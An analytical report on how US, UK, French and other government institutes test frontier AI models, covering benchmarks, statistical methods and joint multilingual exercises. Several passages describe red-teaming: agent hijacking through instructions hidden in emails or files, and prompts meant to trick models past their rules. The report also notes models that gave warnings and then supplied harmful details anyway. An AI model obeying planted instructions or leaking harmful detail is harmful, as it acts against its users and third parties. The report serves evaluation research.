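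ARIA gave ITL's staff experience they had lacked. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes Przybocki, then head of the Information Access Division, as saying that human testers could reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". This is close to the search for unknown threats that NIST had left to outside teams in TrojAI. By late 2024 NIST was organising a form of elicitation, in which red teamers tried to bring out behaviour that the chatbots' makers wanted to prevent. The red teamers' skill is harder to judge, because part of their score was the number of successful attacks they reported themselves, and the pilot had no known set of hidden faults against which to check how many they missed.

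The first two programs were slow partly because of their design. A contest with several rounds, or a study with volunteers and annotators, takes longer than running a model on a finished set of questions. For AITE, NIST dates the example model's submission to 1 May 2026, less than three months before the launch. This suggests that ITL could work faster than it did in the earlier programs, which took 14 and 18 months. It doesn't show how quickly the staff could have tested an unreleased model, because NIST had prepared the test itself, with an open-source model and no company to negotiate with.

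AITE could now accept a test of dangerous capabilities without much change to its structure. Another agency could supply hacking exercises or biology questions, and NIST plans to protect sensitive but unclassified data. Classified material would need a different system. That agency would also have to choose which threat to test for, as sponsors did before 2023.

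## What the separately recruited institute built

The AI Safety Institute's job was to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which ITL's three programs did not do. It published its first such test in November 2024, a year after the government founded it. It later became much faster, assessing a Chinese model within seven days of its release in July 2026. Its agent software, most of its test tasks and the person it hired to design its frontier tests came from outside NIST.

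### Leaders from inside and outside NIST

In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser, as the institute's director. Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer. She came from ITL, where she had worked on the 2002 face recognition tests and led the AI RMF.

Raimondo added five more leaders in April. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose model-testing project became METR. The other four took charge of strategy, operations, advice and international work. Of the seven leaders, only Tabassi is known to have come from ITL's evaluation work.

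In March, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment, which was not yet official. VentureBeat attributed the claim to "at least two" anonymous sources, but didn't say how many people had made the threat or whether the sources worked at NIST. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied when the story came out.

Christiano has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to the distant future. Some staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the department had rushed his hiring, and Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

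Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano. He pointed out that President Biden's order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also said the order's deadlines meant NIST had to hire quickly. But he understood why scientists accustomed to "highly grounded" measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks.

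Kaushik's defence is only partly convincing, because Christiano's background was in machine learning, not weapons or biology. He did have experience in testing what models can do, which ITL lacked. The report of resignation threats may well be true, but two anonymous sources can't establish how many people made them. There is no known public record of anyone resigning over the appointment.

### Guidance on misuse and access to models

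On 26 July 2024 the institute published a first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm. The AI RMF had covered this subject in only a few words, although GovAI had asked NIST to treat it separately. The institute issued a second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to US AISI's *Guidelines* (2024).

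In August 2024 the U.S. institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing their models. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that it planned to work with the UK institute on suggestions for making the models safer. The UK institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June, according to Anthropic's Jack Clark, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

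### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes then each ran their own tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They shared initial findings with the company before the release and published a full report on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse.

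For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent on an isolated virtual computer. They first tried the tests on a separate set of tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts and tools that were limiting the model's performance. They warned that users with more time would probably find ways to improve its performance further.

In biology, the American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, the model scored significantly below human experts in every category tested except reading tables. With tools, it outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing only without tools would have led to the wrong conclusion about that category. The test didn't show whether the model could help a beginner at a laboratory bench. The UK institute withheld its biology findings.

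The test of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, covered the same subjects apart from safeguards. The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that Stanford researchers had collected from public competitions. Each model got ten attempts at each exercise, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

| Exercises | Share solved at least once in ten attempts by o1 | Best comparison model |
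|---|---|---|
| Cybench, run by the American institute | 45% | 35% |
| UK set, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| UK set, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 exercises and the other model solved 14. McNemar's test, which NIST's speech testers had known since the 1980s, counts only the exercises that one model solved and the other didn't. The evidence for o1 is strongest if it solved everything the other model did and four more. Even then, the gap could easily be luck, because four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. In the UK results, o1 was level or behind, which is another reason not to call it the better hacker.

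The tested version of o1 also had trouble using tools, so the staff rewrote their agent to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) make no claims about other versions. As a check on construct validity, experts who knew real attacks, from the institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the exercises were.

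These reports give little support to the fear that Christiano's institute would exaggerate danger. The findings were modest, and both reports state that their findings don't show whether a model is safe to release. The tests were also less unusual than one might expect from the dispute over his appointment. ITL's staff could have downloaded LAB-Bench and Cybench too, though they would have had to learn to build and adjust the agents.

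Between October and November, US AISI and UK AISI also joined Singapore AISI in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. The three institutes described this as practice in running tests jointly, not an attempt to learn something new about the model.

### Agents under attack

In January 2025 the institute published its first experiments on *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

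For this work, the staff built a simulated office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built software that searches for attacks suited to a particular model, because testing with a fixed list of attacks often makes models look safer than they are (NIST's March 2026 slides). In TrojAI, NIST had left the search for hidden threats to outside teams, but here the institute's own staff automated the search.

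### Chinese models

After the institute became CAISI in June 2025, most of the model evaluations it published were of Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations, including tests of whether the models repeat Chinese Communist Party positions. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the 2025 evaluation described benchmarks including Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking and Humanity's Last Exam for general knowledge.

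In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had matched models only about two months old. CAISI had fixed its list before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly.

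To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations called *item response theory*. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

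The formula treats ability as a single quantity, but the gap varied greatly between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where both were close to the maximum. On CAISI's hacking exercises, it scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. That difference is a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than the eight-month figure.

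DeepSeek and Z.ai had published their models' parameters, so CAISI could run both models on cloud servers it controlled. It checked its set-up by reproducing scores the developers had reported, much as NIST's face recognition testers compared a vendor's output with their own before a test. For mathematics in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

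CAISI and the UK institute tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets in turning each into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

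Kimi K3 also attempted The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. One completed run is enough to show that this is possible, but the success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%.

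The first July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the second gives it 24%. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so a difference in set-up is more likely than chance to be the cause. The gap is too small to change any conclusion about the model, but a series that tracks progress over time needs to keep such differences under control.

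These reports cover biology in less depth. CAISI's private biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently invented a procedure could therefore look more dangerous than one that gave a short, correct answer. CAISI has a chemistry and biology team and may have tested capabilities more thoroughly in work it hasn't published.

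### Where the tasks and software came from

| Tasks or software | Purpose | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Biology research questions | Outside researchers |
| Cybench | Hacking competition exercises | Stanford University |
| MLAgentBench | AI development tasks | Outside researchers |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, to test safeguards | Outside researchers |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into attacks | Carnegie Mellon University |
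| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | UK institute |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 difficult hacking exercises | CAISI, from Arizona State University's challenges |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | CAISI |
| HijackEval | Agent hijacking | CAISI |
| Inspect | Software for running models as agents | UK institute |

The American institute relied on public benchmarks in 2024 and had several of its own by 2026. It kept PortBench and HijackEval private, which protects them from contamination, just as NIST protected its mugshots by keeping them secret. None of the items in the table came from ITL's evaluation programs, which is unsurprising because tests of speech recognition or face matching contain nothing a hacking test could reuse.

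Borrowing benchmarks saved the institute time, but its staff still had to check them. They fixed bugs in some Cybench exercises and rebuilt Cybench, and later ExploitBench, to run on Inspect.

### Agreements and TRAINS

By March 2026 CAISI had memoranda with frontier developers, the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The memoranda with developers give CAISI access to models before and after release. They also exempt its staff from terms of service that forbid breaking a model's safeguards. The testers used versions of Kimi K3's American competitors without the outer layer of safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

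These memoranda provide for confidential sharing of results, whereas face recognition vendors had to accept publication before NIST tested their software. CAISI's published reports therefore probably don't cover all of its work, and outsiders can't tell how good the rest is.

Research and data agreements bring in private benchmarks and other material. The partners include METR, the policy research organisation RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. More than 290 organisations have also joined through NIST's AI Consortium.

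CAISI set up and chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to draw on expertise within government. Its members are the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security (including CISA) and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They help CAISI test models, and they receive the findings for use in their own work.

ITL could probably have assembled a similar group if it had been given the same instructions. But CAISI chairs the taskforce, so it has more say over which threats to examine than ITL usually had with its sponsors.

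### What NIST's measurement staff added

The older NIST contributed most clearly to the advice on how to test models and report the results. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers tests that a computer can run and score. It takes evaluators through choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's shared tasks had followed much the same order, with a written plan setting out the task and scoring rules before anyone ran a system.

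The resemblance doesn't prove that ITL staff wrote the advice. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's announcement, names no authors and credits both measurement research "at NIST and beyond" and CAISI's work with American developers. The draft has had some influence abroad. In July 2026 an international network of government testers, NAAIMES (2026), referred readers to it and to a protocol from METR for help with testing agents.

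AI 800-3, published in February 2026, has a firmer connection to NIST's earlier measurement programs, because NIST's *New Report* presents it as joint work by CAISI and ITL. It addresses what a benchmark score measures, which evaluators often leave vague. A score of 50% might describe how well a model does on those particular questions, which the report calls *benchmark accuracy*, or estimate how well it would do on all questions of that kind, which the report calls *generalized accuracy*. The uncertainty in the two can be very different.

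In an invented example, a model attempts 100 hacking questions. It always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time, so its average score is 50%. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| What the tester wants to know | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | ±4.4 | ±1.4 |
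| Accuracy on all similar questions | ±9.8 | ±8.9 |

For benchmark accuracy, the only random variation comes from the 20 questions whose results vary between runs. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the standard error with one run is √(20 × 0.25) / 100, or about 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs removes most of that variation. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on whether the tester happened to draw an easier or harder set of 100 questions. Writing more questions reduces that source of error, but repeating the same ones has almost no effect on it.

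If a rival model scored 55% over ten runs, it would almost certainly be better on these 100 questions, but it might not be better at hacking generally, which is what a government usually cares about. Even the wider margin is right only if the questions resemble a random sample of the problems an attacker would face, and competition exercises probably don't.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model*. Like the formula CAISI used for DeepSeek, it estimates models' abilities and the difficulty of each question. It also assumes that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. In a trial with 22 language models and three benchmarks, the method gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions.

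The method can also separate kinds of failure that are indistinguishable in an average score. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the problems about tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the problems about logical arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. A hacker who can try repeatedly would benefit more from inconsistent failures.

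Statisticians in other fields had used mixed models for years, and researchers at the UK institute had already proposed related methods for AI tests with very few results. NIST's longer-serving staff had also dealt with the underlying problem in their speech and search tests.

Judging by the author lists, ITL's direct contribution seems to have been small. Six people wrote AI 800-3, and five of them are also among the eight authors of AI 800-4, a March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after release that carries only CAISI's name. The sixth, Julia Sharp, is therefore the most likely to be from ITL. This is an inference, since NIST's publication lists don't give affiliations, and it doesn't show whether she was at NIST before 2023. None of the six led NIST's speech, search or face tests.

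AI 800-3 also came too late to shape the first frontier tests. In 2024 the two institutes had already calculated their error bars from the variation between tasks, which is a valid way to estimate uncertainty about generalized accuracy. So the testers could handle basic statistics without waiting for ITL, although a paired test would have improved the small Cybench comparison.

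## Countries that gave the work to an existing measurement body

France has come closest to trying the route that the United States didn't take. Its national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, was already testing AI systems when the government made it a founding member of a national institute for AI evaluation. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics. Neither LNE nor NIST gives a tally to support its count. The two counts probably aren't comparable, since one NIST evaluation could cover dozens of systems and LNE doesn't explain what it counts as an evaluation.

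### LNE and INESIA

In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne complained that France had fallen behind the UK, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced AI safety institutes in late 2023. It called for an AI evaluation centre in 2024. That May, LNE and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, agreed to set up an evaluation programme and a centre to run it, according to LNE's *AI* (2024).

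On 31 January 2025 the French government launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Its four members are LNE (France's measurement laboratory), Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government office of experts on digital regulation. This gave LNE a partner that knew about hacking, which ITL's evaluation staff would also have needed. None of the four specialises in biology.

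Fabien Le Voyer of Inria explained in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025) that INESIA has no legal personality and that its launch created no new organisation. The members' own staff therefore presumably do the testing, under the direction of two government offices, one for national security and one for business. Inria leads the research programme, but it is less clear how the members divide the testing.

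INESIA's assignment is also much broader than that of the American or British institute. Le Voyer said that it would compare models with one another and develop metrics and test methods for all the systems covered by the EU's AI Act, including many that are neither generative nor advanced. Securing advanced models is one of its three missions, alongside evaluating reliability and supporting regulation.

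Two early projects show this breadth. Inria announced a public ranking of how well language models perform in French, made with LNE and others, that would include questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. In February 2025 ANSSI published *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques*, an analysis of cyber risks linked to AI that had contributions from the other three members and did not include a model test.

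Neither LNE nor INESIA is known to have led a test of a dangerous capability or to have received a model from a developer before release. This is weak evidence that neither has done so, because these descriptions of INESIA date from its first weeks and governments may keep security tests private. The best-documented French tests of general-purpose models took place in joint exercises with other countries.

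### One test in ten languages

The government institutes belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, was the practice run on Llama 3.1. The second, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards still work in other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

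Singapore's institute ran the tests on two models with published parameters, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Members translated the prompts into nine more languages, though only part of the set for some of them, then judged the answers in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia also repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own set-ups.

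On average, human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they did worse in English. Safeguards against trickery were generally the weakest.

Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Even an accurately translated prompt could be invalid as a test. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the team was judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016, so helping someone copy it was no longer a failure.

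A language model also judged the answers, and it disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, which the automatic judge passed because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the sample would need. The automatic judge passed this answer, but the human judge failed it. As in TREC's tests of written answers, a lenient judge distorts a pass rate more than a ranking.

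### Agents, tools and fraud

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. The table lists the main documented contributions.

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran the fraud and leakage tests |
| UK | Led the hacking tests and ran some of them |
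| France | 13 fraud tasks from a public benchmark, French results, a new prompt for the automatic judge |
| Canada | Farsi results, analysis of the hacking tests |
| Kenya | Ten new fraud tasks, analysis of the hacking tests |
| South Korea | Tests of model size and settings, analysis of the hacking tests |
| Australia | Ran hacking tests, checked Singapore's marking in English |
| Japan | Checked Singapore's marking in English |
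| European Commission | Ran hacking tests |

France does not appear among the members that ran or analysed the hacking tests, the part of the exercise closest to a test of dangerous capabilities. Its fraud tasks measured whether an agent would refuse or ignore a harmful instruction, not how much damage it could do.

For the fraud and leakage tests, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the requests were vague or carelessly worded, and a safe agent would ask a question or leave out a password.

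The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Human and automatic judges disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the judge, which was more often than they had disagreed about chat answers. In one case an agent received a request to move money out of stolen accounts, and the automatic judges classified the request as harmless.

Human annotators also disagreed at times about whether a task was malicious, or whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The larger agent's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section, perhaps because the teams treated unscorable tasks differently.

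Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because translators who changed a name in a task also had to change it in the code that looks it up. Some tools failed because translators had changed the name in only one of the two places. The Canadian team left most of the code in English, as Farsi-speaking programmers do, but found that mixing it with right-to-left text made the material tiring to check.

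These failures could make a model look safe. On the leakage tasks, the smaller agent's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. An agent passed a task with a hidden instruction if the attack failed, even if it failed only because the agent couldn't carry out an instruction in Farsi. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. This is an example of poor construct validity, and finding it took people who knew both Farsi and how the test worked.

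France's main change to the method addressed a related weakness. The original prompt asked the automatic judge to decide whether a task was malicious and then whether the agent had behaved acceptably. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious, so the French team removed the first step. It also added a question about whether the tools had worked, which helps testers distinguish an agent that won't do harm from one that can't. As a proof of concept, the team tried the new prompt on one model that it ran itself. Experienced evaluators of any kind of system might have made the same improvement, and it is the clearest sign in these exercises of what a measurement tradition could add. But contributors are named without their employers, so Inria or PEReN may deserve the credit instead of LNE.

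The statistical analysis was less careful. In the French section, the larger agent passed 51% of tasks in French and 60% in English, based on a single run in each language. If the two results were independent, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. McNemar's test would have been more informative, since the tasks were the same in both languages. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small for firm conclusions and put more weight on patterns of behaviour.

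### Shared hacking exercises

The hacking tests used Cybench and another public set, InterCode, with 79 easier exercises. The testers used the American institute's version of Cybench, though the institute isn't listed as a participant. They gave two models with published parameters ten attempts at each exercise, then varied one setting at a time.

The choice of exercises affected the two models' success more than any setting did. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt made almost no difference, because both models had stopped improving before 1 million. The stronger models that the UK institute tested in 2026 were still improving at 50 million, so a limit that is more than enough for one model can be far too low for another. Seah and colleagues recommend checking the limit on a comparable model before a full test.

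Faulty test environments had a larger effect. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a lost connection, in 13% of one model's failures on InterCode and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, the instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". This mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The exercise's own report also contains a small mistake. In the detailed results, a higher *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's output more random, worsens the performance of Model E and doesn't affect Model F. The list of key findings swaps the two models.

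### Canada and Singapore

Canada's National Research Council, a long-established public research body, would be a natural second case. But the joint reports credit the Canadian work to the country's AI safety institute and don't give the contributors' employers, so they don't show how much of it an existing laboratory did. The work on Cantonese and Farsi was strong, but it dealt with safeguards and language. The Canadian team contributed analysis to the hacking tests.

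Singapore's existing regulator for information and communications technology has its own testing programme. Siew (2025), in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, reports that the regulator was extending a scheme for checking the accuracy of generative AI and improving its guardrails to cover agents, data leaks and hidden instructions. The scheme is closer to ITL's ARIA than to a test of dangerous capabilities. Testing by Singapore's institute is better documented, since it ran two large multilingual exercises, but the reports on those exercises don't establish whether its staff came from an older body.

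### The British contrast

The UK built its institute largely with new hires. The institute was announced in late 2023 and had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, seven months before France launched INESIA. By 2026 it was publishing results from long simulated network attacks of its own design. No comparable work from LNE or INESIA is known. On the public record, the new organisation moved faster than France's coalition of existing organisations and went much further in testing dangerous capabilities.

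New recruits may explain only part of that difference. The UK institute started more than a year earlier, with its own staff and budget, while INESIA presumably depends on what its four members can spare from other work. The British government also told its institute to concentrate on the most advanced models, and developers agreed to provide them before release. LNE's assignment includes helping to apply a law that covers many kinds of AI system, which it could be doing well without writing any hacking exercises.

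The joint exercises don't distinguish between these explanations either. Most of the models they tested had published parameters, so members needed little cooperation from developers, and the exercises' stated purpose was to improve testing methods. They show that teams from several countries could run agents, find faults in a test and repair some of them within months. But the UK institute led the hacking tests, so the exercises can't show whether the other members would have produced those tests without it.
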